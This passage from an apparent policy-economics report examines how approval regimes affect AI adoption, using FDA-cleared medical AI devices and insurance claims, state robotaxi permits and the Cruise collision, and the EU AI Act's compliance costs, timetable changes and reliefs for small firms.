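The results are also old. The managers answered by September 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, when adopting AI usually meant a specialised project in areas such as image recognition or machine translation. Gillespie and colleagues found that across 17 countries, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34 percent in 2022 to 71 percent in 2024. Managers who already depend on AI might respond less to news of a law than those still deciding whether to try it, or they might respond more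 because a law could affect more of their systems. Repeating the experiment with a fifth text, about duties on suppliers, would test both sides of the argument on the same managers.

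## AI that already needs approval: medical software and robotaxis

By September 2026 the United States had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI, but insurance claims show substantial use of only a few. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are most common in California, although its permit rules are stricter than those in Arizona or Texas. These markets show what buyers do after an agency approves an AI product, whereas the managers in the survey experiment could only predict their own behaviour. The markets do not show what the same buyers would have done without approval, because hospitals cannot legally buy unauthorised diagnostic systems.

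### How the FDA authorises AI devices

The FDA generally treats software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. Makers can take one of three routes to market:

- 510(k) clearance, for a product that is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Tests on stored images or records are often enough.
- A De Novo request, for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk. Once the FDA grants it, later products can claim to be equivalent to this one.
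- Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices. This is the route for stents, and it usually requires clinical trials.

Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 devices up to 2023, of which 668 had 510(k) clearance, 20 had De Novo authorisation and 3 had premarket approval. The public summaries described a study for only 368 of them, and six of those studies were randomised trials. Where a summary gave the sample size, the median was 300. Cleared devices may read scans accurately, but *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) found that almost none had been tested for whether they help patients.

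This route is also cheap. In the 2025 fiscal year the FDA charged about $24,000 to review a 510(k) application and about $541,000 for a premarket approval, with discounts for small firms. MedTech Dive, which tracks the FDA's list, counted 331 new AI devices in 2025, the most in any year. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports 740 manufacturers, about two-thirds of them with a single device, and the 13 most active firms hold only 17.3 percent of authorisations. Small firms therefore enter in large numbers under this safety rule, which counts against the entry-cost argument in its general form.

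Generative AI is the exception. None of the 1,614 devices uses it, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA (2026) was still asking manufacturers and doctors how it should test such products, with comments due by 19 October 2026. Companies therefore have little guidance on what an application should contain, and Stern linked this kind of uncertainty to slow approval of new medical devices. They can avoid the problem by selling software for tasks such as note-taking, which generally falls outside device regulation.

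### Use after clearance

American doctors bill insurers with standard codes, and some of these codes apply only to AI products. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for these codes in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*. They found 16 billable AI procedures, although the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices by then.

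| Procedure | Example product | Billable since | Claims | Share of AI claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood flow in the heart arteries | HeartFlow | 2018 | 67,306 | 73.6% |
| Diabetic eye disease | LumineticsCore | 2021 | 15,097 | 16.5% |
| Plaque in the heart arteries | Cleerly | 2021 | 4,459 | 4.9% |
| Liver scan | LiverMultiScan | 2021 | 2,428 | 2.7% |
| Twelve others | | 2022 or 2023 | 2,220 | 2.4% |

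Two of the twelve had no claims, and three had one each. If each procedure counts as one supplier, the concentration index is about 5,700. Use can therefore be highly concentrated even where many firms have permission to sell.

This is partly because half of the procedures had been billable for about a year or less. But the codes for eye disease, plaque and the liver scan all date from January 2021, and the eye disease code had six times as many claims as the liver scan code.

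Later studies found similar patterns. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, found 14,133 uses among almost 16 million privately insured adults between 2018 and 2023. Annual use rose from 335 to 6,939, but only about one adult in 1,900 had received any of these services, and the heart test accounted for three-quarters of all uses. Zink, Boone and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare*, found that claims for that test in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, rose from 1,083 in 2018 to 12,363 in 2022. A fifth of the hospitals that used the test submitted two-thirds of the claims.

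None of these studies show how many cleared devices go unused. Most AI devices are for radiology, where hospitals often bill under a general code or get the software as part of a scanner. In both cases, billing claims don't identify the software separately. In March 2026, the data company Serif Health could still track only 21 groups of AI procedures through billing codes. The claims are better evidence of the relative use of these procedures than of the use of medical AI as a whole.

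### Payment, liability and workflow

Every product in the table could be sold legally, yet their use ranged from almost nothing to 67,306 claims. Clearance may be necessary for doctors to trust a device, but it can't explain why some cleared devices are used more than others.

Payment explains more about adoption. According to *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*, the only machine-learning tools with permanent billing codes by late 2024 were the heart test and the eye test, which had the most claims. Others had temporary codes, which let a doctor record the service but do not guarantee payment. But adoption probably also influences payment, because the American Medical Association, which issues the codes, uses the temporary ones partly to find out whether a service is used widely enough to deserve a permanent one.

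A billing code also doesn't ensure that the service pays for itself. Wu and colleagues report that Medicare paid $930 for the heart test in a doctor's office but $45 for the eye test, and cite an argument that clinics may lose money on every patient they screen. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US* (Shah, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examined the eye test's use across a network of health care organisations. Adoption was low, according to Ophthalmology Times, although the code had existed since January 2021.

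Radiologists, however, started using AI before payment was reliable. Morton reports in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* that they sent Medicare 1,507 claims for AI services in 2018 and 53,586 in 2023. Medicare paid only 31.8 percent of the 2023 claims, and the researchers could not tell why it refused the rest. Some hospitals may have expected to recover the money elsewhere, or wanted the tool even without payment.

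Computer-aided detection, an older product that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, shows that payment can drive adoption without much benefit to patients. Medicare began to pay extra for it in the early 2000s, and within about a decade American radiologists used it on most screening mammograms. Early studies had found up to 20 percent better detection, but Wu and colleagues cite later research that found no tangible benefit for women, so approval and wide use were poor evidence that the product worked.

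Liability should also matter, since the White Paper's case for regulation rests partly on legal certainty. FDA authorisation provides only limited certainty. American courts have held that premarket approval blocks many state-law suits over a device's design, but 510(k) clearance, the only kind of authorisation almost all AI devices have, generally does not. Doctors who rely on the software can also be sued for malpractice. The eye test is an exception because its maker, Digital Diagnostics, has said that it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses. The test still did not spread easily, which suggests that fear of lawsuits was not the main obstacle.

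Hospitals also have to fit the software into their work. In the study by Zink and colleagues, only 43 percent of hospitals performed the kind of scan that the heart test requires, and 17 percent of those billed Medicare for the AI analysis. The hospitals that billed for it were larger and more often profitable. Wu and colleagues found at least one AI claim in 71 percent of postal areas with an academic hospital, compared with 9 percent of those without one. They also cite a survey in which European health care providers named budgets and integration with existing computer systems as the main obstacles to using approved AI.

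Trust is still hard to rule out as a reason for adoption. Academic hospitals have more money and technical staff, but they also have more people able to judge a new tool. The heart test had better evidence than most rivals, and cardiologists' guidelines backed it. Stents sold better as trial results came in, and the same may have happened with the heart test. But its evidence and payment arrived together, so the claims data can't separate their effects.

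### Robotaxi permits in three states

Robotaxis need permission from states rather than a single national agency, so the rules a company faces vary by state. California's rules are the most demanding of the three compared here. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. An applicant needs $5 million in insurance or an equivalent bond and must report collisions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. In August 2023, it allowed Waymo and Cruise to sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour.

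Arizona asks a company to state in writing that its driverless cars obey traffic law and can stop safely if the system fails. In 2017, Texas allowed any driverless car that was insured, recorded its data and could follow traffic law, and barred cities from adding their own rules. A 2025 law added a state authorisation, but Texas still requires much less review than California.

The lighter rules got the service to customers sooner. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began selling driverless rides to the general public around Phoenix in 2020, about three years before it could charge for them in San Francisco. Phoenix's wide roads and low rainfall were also attractions.

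By 2026, however, Waymo had far more cars in California. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces Bloomberg's breakdown of the fleet:

| City | State rules | Paid driverless rides since | Cars, September 2026 | Service area (square miles) | Cars per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Strict | 2023 | over 1,200 | over 330 | about 3.6 |
| Los Angeles | Strict | 2024 | over 900 | over 120 | about 7.5 |
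| Phoenix | Light | 2020 | over 500 | 350 | about 1.4 |
| Austin | Light | 2025 | over 300 | 150 | about 2.0 |
| Dallas | Light | 2026 | 100 | 50 | about 2.0 |

Waymo would probably have sent many cars to San Francisco and Los Angeles under any law that let it operate, because both cities are large and rich and San Francisco is close to its headquarters. Its business there is therefore not evidence that the permits increased adoption. But strict permits did not stop a firm that could meet them from building its biggest business in California.

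For a firm like Waymo, the delay from needing approval may now be small. The California Public Utilities Commission approved its expansion to San Diego in mid-August 2026, and Waymo opened there on 1 September, the same day as in Tampa and Denver. However, it might have been ready in San Diego earlier.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's only rival in paid driverless rides in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

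Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. The DMV said the staff showed it video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, had trouble with the internet connection and never pointed out the dragging.

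On 24 October California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because of the risk to the public and the information Cruise had withheld. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, including in Arizona and Texas, where no state agency had ordered it to.

Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

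The permit let California remove a company quickly, but only after someone was badly hurt. The process also depended on the company telling the truth about the accident, and a regulator that relies on a firm's own account isn't in a much better position than the firm's customers.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and passed 100,000 that August, according to Quartz. It reached 500,000 in March 2026, as Oh reports in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Growth then seems to have slowed. The investment research company Sacra still put the figure at "more than 500,000" on 4 November 2026, although Waymo had entered several more cities and aimed to reach a million a week that year.

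California publishes far better data, because the CPUC requires quarterly reports on rides, miles and collisions. Hubbard (2026) used these reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to calculate that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier. That was about 70 percent of the national total if the total was only slightly above 500,000, and a smaller share if it was well above that. Arizona and Texas do not publish comparable counts, so nobody outside the company can say for certain whether use grew faster under strict permits or light ones.

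Ride counts are also an uncertain measure of trust, because they depend on how many cars Waymo runs and where. In 2026 it took its cars off freeways for more than two months. California rides averaged around 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September after freeway service began to return. That increase of about a quarter came from the service becoming more useful rather than from passengers trusting it more.

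For much of its history Waymo had waiting lists, so more trust would have produced longer queues rather than more rides. This may be changing. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, in which case people's willingness to ride will start to affect the number of rides. Hubbard also suggests that cars were preparing for new areas or were badly placed after the freeway pause.

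### What passengers can judge

Waymo calculates that its cars had 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles (Electrek, 2026). Waymo chose the method, but the difference is so large that modest errors would not reverse it. The distance is too short for a reliable comparison of deaths. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so about 1.5 deaths would be expected with human drivers over that distance.

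California's collision figures include any contact, however minor. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026 (6.0 per million miles), down from 291 in the second quarter despite driving more miles. Human drivers have no good equivalent figure, because people rarely report scraped bumpers.

A passenger could not learn any of this from riding, only whether the car brakes smoothly and arrives on time. The average ride in California was 4.25 miles, so someone who takes 100 of them travels 425 miles. At 6 collisions per million miles, their chance of being in a collision is about 0.26 percent. Even if the cars crashed ten times as often, more than 97 percent of such passengers would complete all 100 rides without a collision.

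People seem to become more confident in robotaxis after riding in one. The market research company J.D. Power found in 2023 that people who had ridden in one were much more confident in them than people who had not. Part of that difference must come from who chooses to ride, because frightened people mostly stay away. A survey of the same people before and after their first ride would be much better evidence.

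There is even less evidence that the permit built trust. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said that "consumers are adopting it, the safety case is being made", crediting the company's record rather than its regulators. People in Phoenix used the service for years without a California-style permit. The permit may still have helped indirectly by making San Francisco officials willing to tolerate the cars, but ride counts would not show that.

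### Whether Cruise's failure hurt its rivals

An accident at one company can damage the whole industry if buyers cannot tell the companies apart. Even firms that would be careful without safety rules therefore have a commercial reason to want them, because other firms' carelessness hurts their business.

Waymo's ridership does not show such damage. It grew about tenfold in the year after Cruise stopped, McKay reports in *Waymo Secures $5.6 Billion to Expand Robotaxi Service Across U.S. Cities*. But during that year Waymo also opened its San Francisco service to everyone, expanded in Los Angeles, and picked up customers who could no longer call a Cruise car. It might have grown faster if the collision had never happened.

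Opinion surveys help a little here because they do not depend on the number of cars. In the American Automobile Association's (AAA) annual survey, 68 percent of drivers said they were afraid of self-driving vehicles in early 2023, before the collision, and 66 percent said so in early 2024, a few months after it. The share fell to 61 percent in 2025. Fear did not rise nationally, though a national survey could miss a drop in confidence in San Francisco.

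The reaction was different in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The share of drivers who told AAA they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent that spring. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot system also died in California in the same month as the Uber crash, so the Uber crash may not explain the whole increase.

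One explanation for the difference is that California had two licensed companies by late 2023 and suspended only one. Waymo kept its permit, so the public could see that the regulator considered the problem specific to Cruise. But Arizona's governor also singled out Uber in 2018, and fear rose anyway. The difference may also have arisen because a death is more shocking than an injury, or because many people had seen robotaxis working by 2023. Two accidents are far too few to tell which explanation is right.

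The clearest effect on the market was that San Francisco went from two paid driverless services to one. Strict enforcement may raise trust in the firms that remain, but here it also left one firm with a monopoly, at least for a time.

### Tesla and the others

Tesla entered the robotaxi market in June 2025 with a small service in Austin, Texas, for invited customers. An employee sat in the passenger seat and could stop the car. That summer Tesla also started a ride service in the San Francisco area, but with a person in the driver's seat, because it had no permit for driverless rides in California. The difference seems to support the argument that regulation raises entry costs, but Tesla had not applied for the driverless permits, so it isn't clear whether the requirements kept it out or its system was not ready. The employee in the Austin cars suggests that readiness was at least part of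 the problem.

Besides state permission, Amazon's Zoox needed an exemption from federal vehicle standards because its vehicle has no steering wheel. It began offering free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco two months later.

The number of companies with a California permit to test with a safety driver fell from more than 60 in 2020 to around 30 in 2025. Permit costs probably didn't cause this. Argo AI tested in Texas and Florida as well as California, and closed in 2022 when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. A $5 million bond is small compared with the $16 billion that Waymo raised in February 2026. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of that year on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The technology costs so much that even a state with no permits would have few robotaxi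 companies.

Waiting for permission may burden companies more than application fees do. A company that spends $2 billion a quarter and waits three months loses far more than any application fee, although it can use the time to test or to earn money in another state. Waymo operated in Phoenix while it waited for California. Nobody can firmly separate the effect of the permits from the effects of Waymo's money, its technology and the cities' own attractions, because one company dominates the market and it chose its roughly fifteen cities itself.

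## The EU AI Act and early American AI laws

The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet measure whether they lead people to use AI more. Estimates of their cost run from about 9,000 euros per system to more than 350,000 euros in the first year for a firm that starts from nothing. American laws have taken effect sooner in a few places, but they are narrower. New York City requires employers to publish audits of hiring tools, but few have done so. California and New York State have aimed their laws on advanced AI mainly at the largest developers.

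### What the Act requires

The European Commission divides AI systems into four levels of risk:

- The Act bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- High-risk systems can go on sale only if they meet a set of requirements. Examples are software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers, and safety components in products such as surgical robots.
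- Chatbots and image generators fall under transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content.
- Everything else, which is most AI, carries minimal risk and no comparable duties.

The EU AI Act places most obligations on the provider, the firm that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks, train and test the system on suitable data, and document how it works. The system must keep logs, allow human oversight, and be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. It must then carry out the conformity assessment, register the system in an EU database, and monitor it for faults after the sale.

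Among stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones such as facial recognition can currently require an outside assessor. Providers of CV-sorting or credit-scoring software assess their own systems.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules because their developers cannot foresee every use. Providers must give technical information to regulators and to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The threshold does not depend on the provider's size, so a start-up that crossed it would have largely the same duties as Google.

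### What applies now

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The European Parliament and Council postponed them that July through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic content |
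| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or of children; marking of content from older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

Legislators feared that keeping the old date would significantly increase costs, because technical standards and national authorities would not be ready by then. A firm cannot easily show that its system is accurate enough before anyone has agreed on how to measure accuracy. Stern linked this kind of uncertainty to slow approval of new medical devices.

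Opinions differ on how much else changed. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), businesses have more time but not materially less work. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, by contrast, criticizes the wider package for lacking a full impact assessment and relying on one-sided estimates of savings, and warns that looser rules could entrench large foreign technology companies, which already dominate many of these markets.

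Delay disadvantages firms that prepared early, because a provider that paid to be ready by August 2026 now has to compete for another 16 months with rivals that have not. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, describes similar frustration with the EU's wider simplification drive. Companies and trade bodies that had asked for simpler rules told Politico that the effort was too slow, too costly and too complicated.

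The duties now in force provide little evidence on whether regulation increases adoption by building trust. Chatbot notices let users know they are talking to a machine but give no information about the quality of its answers. An employer choosing CV-sorting software in late 2026 has no AI Act mark to look for, and a job applicant has no assurance that the provider has met the Act's standards on data or accuracy.

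### What compliance might cost

The Commission paid for a study of compliance costs before it published its draft law in April 2021. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, used the example of a system that costs 170,000 euros to develop. They listed the tasks that each requirement would create, estimated the hours from standard tables used by the German government, and checked the results with experts and companies.

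| Requirement | Cost for one system (euros) |
|---|---|
| Training data | 2,763 |
| Documents and records | 4,390 |
| Information for users | 3,627 |
| Human oversight | 7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 10,733 |
| Total | 29,277 |

The annual total equals 17 percent of the development cost. Labour accounts for 10,977 euros, and outside data, services and extra staff make up the rest. Renda and colleagues expected the total to fall by about 36 percent, to roughly 18,700 euros, because firms would do some of this work without a law and get quicker with practice.

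The quality management system would cost much more, at 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up and another 71,400 euros a year to maintain. One expert whom Renda and colleagues consulted gave a lower range of 80,000 to 160,000 euros for an organisation with 100 employees. A provider that needed an outside examination of a single product would pay another 16,800 to 23,000 euros.

All of these figures leave out external legal advice, which small firms are more likely to need because they have no lawyers on staff. The study's average testing cost of 10,000 euros is also uncertain, because costs in comparable industries ranged from 100 to 1,000,000 euros and experts thought the average was too low for AI.

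The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* then gave much lower numbers. It put the cost of meeting the requirements at 6,000 to 7,000 euros per application, and the cost of checking compliance at another 3,000 to 7,500. It also included 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year, mainly for human oversight by the firm that uses the system. The Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board had given an early version of the assessment a negative opinion.

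A large part of the difference comes from the quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left it out because most companies that make AI already have one, and said that counting it would be "misleading". That may be true of medical device makers, but Renda and colleagues had found that small firms were less likely to have such a system already. They warned that the set-up cost could deter newcomers in lightly regulated industries, "effectively setting up an entry barrier and dampening market competition".

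The study the Commission paid for supports the entry-cost argument, at least for firms without a quality management system. But Renda and colleagues cautioned against overstating the harm, and expected a moderate effect on small firms' survival if the law covered only high-risk systems, which it does.

### The dispute over the total bill

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), predicted that the Act would cost the European economy more than 30 billion euros by 2025. The figure made headlines around the world and drew a rebuttal from CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the Commission's study.

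CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) suggests that the Center had probably multiplied all expected AI investment by the 17 percent figure. That calculation assumes that every AI system is high-risk and that no company would have done any of the work anyway. Correcting the two assumptions in turn shows how much they matter:

| Assumptions | Total by 2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI investment bears the full 17 percent | €30 billion |
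| Only 10 percent of AI is high-risk | 30 × 0.10 = €3 billion |
| Existing practice and learning also cut costs by 36 percent | 3 × 0.64 = €1.9 billion |

The Commission thought that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk, which would put the last figure between about 1 and 2.9 billion euros. CEPS is clearly right that 30 billion was a gross exaggeration. The Center also counted whole sectors such as education and health as high-risk, when the Act covers only specific uses within them. In education, for example, the draft covered software that assesses students or decides who gets a place.

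The European Commission's own total, in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), was lower still, at between 100 and 500 million euros by 2025. That was up to 4 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI, with another 2 to 5 percent for verification. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act*, point out that the Commission left out some of the study's cost categories. They advise treating the two documents as separate sources, which they say the Center failed to do.

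The two think tanks disagree much less about small firms. The Center put the cost at up to 400,000 euros for a small business with one high-risk product. CEPS thinks the Center added the study's upper estimate for setting up a quality management system (330,000 euros) to a year's upkeep (71,400 euros). CEPS replied that only a firm with no such system would pay the full amount, but conceded that these were "relevant costs, especially for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). New firms, which matter most for entry, will usually have no such system.

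Voss (2022), then a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that this cost would reduce an average small firm's profits by 40 percent, assuming turnover of 10 million euros and a profit margin of 10 percent. The arithmetic is correct for the first year, when 400,000 euros comes out of a profit of 1 million. In later years the upkeep would take about 7 percent of profits. But most small European firms have turnover well below 10 million euros, so for many the burden would be heavier than in his example.

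The high-risk duties did not apply in 2025, so neither these totals nor the Center's forecast that the Act would reduce European investment in AI by 20 percent can be checked against events. The Commission rejected the investment forecast at the time, Tech Monitor reported. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT and the surge of investment that followed. The costs per system and per firm are a better guide than the totals because they do not depend on the size of the market.

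### The cost per customer

Suppose that two firms each sell one high-risk system, one to 100 customers and the other to 10,000. Dividing the official estimates by the number of customers gives the following:

| Costs included | Total for the firm (euros) | Per customer, 100 customers | Per customer, 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission: requirements and verification | 9,000–14,500 | 90–145 | 0.90–1.45 |
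| Study: requirements for one system | 29,277 | 293 | 2.93 |
| Study: requirements plus a new quality management system, first year | 222,277–359,277 | 2,223–3,593 | 22–36 |
| Study: requirements plus upkeep, later years | 100,677 | 1,007 | 10 |

The smaller firm pays a hundred times as much per customer in every row, because the calculation treats all the costs as fixed. How much the added cost matters depends on the price of the software. A bank that pays 50,000 euros a year for credit-scoring software would hardly notice another 1,007 euros. A small employer that pays 1,200 euros a year for a hiring tool would see the price nearly double.

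Trust could make up for the cost if it brought in enough new customers. Suppose each customer contributes 2,000 euros a year towards the firm's costs and profit. To cover 100,677 euros in each later year, either firm needs about 50 more customers, which is an increase of 50 percent for the small firm and 0.5 percent for the large one.

The Commission argues that small firms gain more from trust because large companies can already rely on their brands. Evidence from eBay supports this reasoning, since the site's badge helped sellers with short records most. But eBay could award the badge using data it already had, and sellers didn't have to build a quality management system to earn it. A small AI firm would need a much larger gain in trust than an eBay seller to benefit overall.

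Firms with several products have a further advantage because they can spread most of the cost of a quality management system across those products. A firm with ten high-risk systems would pay 7,140 euros per system for upkeep, while a firm with one would pay 71,400. Two firms with the same number of customers can therefore face quite different costs.

### Reliefs for small firms

The original Act included several concessions to small firms, and the Omnibus extended many of them to "small mid-caps". These are companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to 150 million euros in turnover, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by a technology trade association that had lobbied for the change. The main reliefs are:

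- Small firms and small mid-caps may use a simplified form for technical documentation, which outside assessors must accept.
- A quality management system can be proportionate to the size of the firm. A simplified version that only microenterprises could use before is now open to all small and medium-sized firms.
- Maximum fines are lower. Most breaches carry a limit of 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for these firms the lower amount applies.
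- They get priority access to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing a system before sale, if the EU's AI Office sets one up. Each country must also have access to a national sandbox by August 2027.

For a company with 100 million euros in turnover, the change lowers the maximum fine for most breaches from 15 million to 3 million euros. Small mid-caps do not get this reduction for banned practices.

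The simplified quality management system could save the most money, but nobody has published a reliable figure for it. If it cost half as much to set up as the study's lower estimate, a firm with 100 customers would still pay about 1,258 euros per customer in the first year. Small firms must reach the same level of protection as large ones, so the relief affects how they show compliance more than what they must achieve.

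Under the old rules, a firm could lose its reliefs just as it outgrew the official definition of a small business. That gave it a reason to stay small, or at least made growth more expensive. Extending the reliefs to mid-sized companies also reduces this problem.

The Commission decided against exempting small firms entirely, arguing that a small software company can affect millions of people and that an exemption would undermine trust. The concern about trust is consistent with the lemons problem, since buyers who cannot tell exempt products from regulated ones may distrust both.

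Small firms that build on another company's AI can also be refused the help they need to comply. If a firm turns an existing system into a high-risk product, it takes over the provider's duties, and the Omnibus requires the original provider to supply documents, disclose known limitations and give technical access. But the original provider can avoid this obligation by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A start-up might then have to choose another supplier.

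### Advantages for systems already on the market

Under the Act, a high-risk system lawfully on sale before the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that selling a single unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

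A provider that launches hiring software in November 2027 can sell it to private employers without meeting any of the high-risk duties, while one that launches identical software in January 2028 has to meet them all. This advantage for existing suppliers is clearer than any in the cost estimates because it does not depend on their size.

The exemption for systems already on the market may not last long for software that changes often, since a significant change brings the full duties into effect. But this rule gives providers a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make a system safer. Buyers in 2028 will find both exempt systems and systems subject to the full duties on sale. The CE mark could help them tell the two apart, if they know what it means.

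### Adoption before the duties begin

European firms have taken up AI quickly while waiting for the Act. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten employees every year:

| Share of EU firms using AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (10–49 employees) | 11% | 17% |
| Medium (50–249 employees) | 21% | 30% |
| Large (250 or more) | 41% | 55% |
| All | 13.5% | 20% |

Adoption rose most in percentage points among large firms, but it grew proportionally faster among small firms, which started from a lower level. The figures suggest that the Act has not halted adoption, but they are not evidence that it has helped, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply, most business uses of AI are not high-risk, and generative AI was also spreading in countries without such a law.

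Eurostat also asks firms that considered AI why they did not adopt it. Lack of expertise has been the most common reason, and a safety rule may increase the need for skilled staff. Other possible answers include high costs, privacy concerns, and unclear legal consequences, such as who is liable for damage.

The answer about legal consequences is the most relevant to the Act, but it is ambiguous. Some firms may be waiting for a law that settles who is responsible, which would support the Commission's case for legal certainty. Others may be holding back because they do not understand existing law. A survey that asked firms which rule they had in mind would be more useful.

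Patents are even less informative at this stage. The subsidies that complicate Tomić and Dragičević's results for the AI Act also affect patents, and patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing. The first applications filed after the Act entered into force in August 2024 therefore appeared only in early 2026.

Studies of investment or start-ups have a similar problem until December 2027. They can detect firms' expectations, which matter because a founder may avoid a market years before a duty applies. But they cannot detect how buyers respond to products that meet the standard, because no product is required to meet it yet.

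### Products delayed or withheld in Europe

Several well-known AI products reached the EU late or only in part, and critics often blame AI regulation. In the main cases up to 2025, the companies or regulators instead cited the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to rivals.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law mainly at issue |
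|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Launched in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and United Kingdom | GDPR |
| Meta AI assistant | Paused in June 2024, launched with fewer features in March 2025 | GDPR |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Withheld from EU-based developers from 2024 | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation; its dispute with regulators concerned the GDPR |
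| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | DMA |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | Arrived in late 2025, about three months late | DMA |

Bard is the clearest case of a regulator causing the delay. Google had planned an earlier launch, but the Irish data protection authority said the company had not given it enough information about privacy. Google then added more explanations and controls for users. Europeans got the chatbot later but with somewhat better protection, much as Italians did with ChatGPT.

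Apple's delays are harder to interpret because the explanation comes from Apple, which argued that opening its features to competitors could put users' privacy and security at risk. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that Apple was using AI to shut out competition. A company that wants a law changed has a reason to make the law's effects visible, so a delay does not prove that the company could not have complied sooner.

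These cases show that European rules can reduce the choice of AI products, at least for a time. They provide little evidence about entry by new firms, since Google, Meta and Apple are among the world's largest companies. If anything, a delay at a large company gives smaller rivals some months without its competition. The DMA's obligations apply only to the largest platforms, and legislators designed them to make entry easier.

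### New York City's audits of hiring tools

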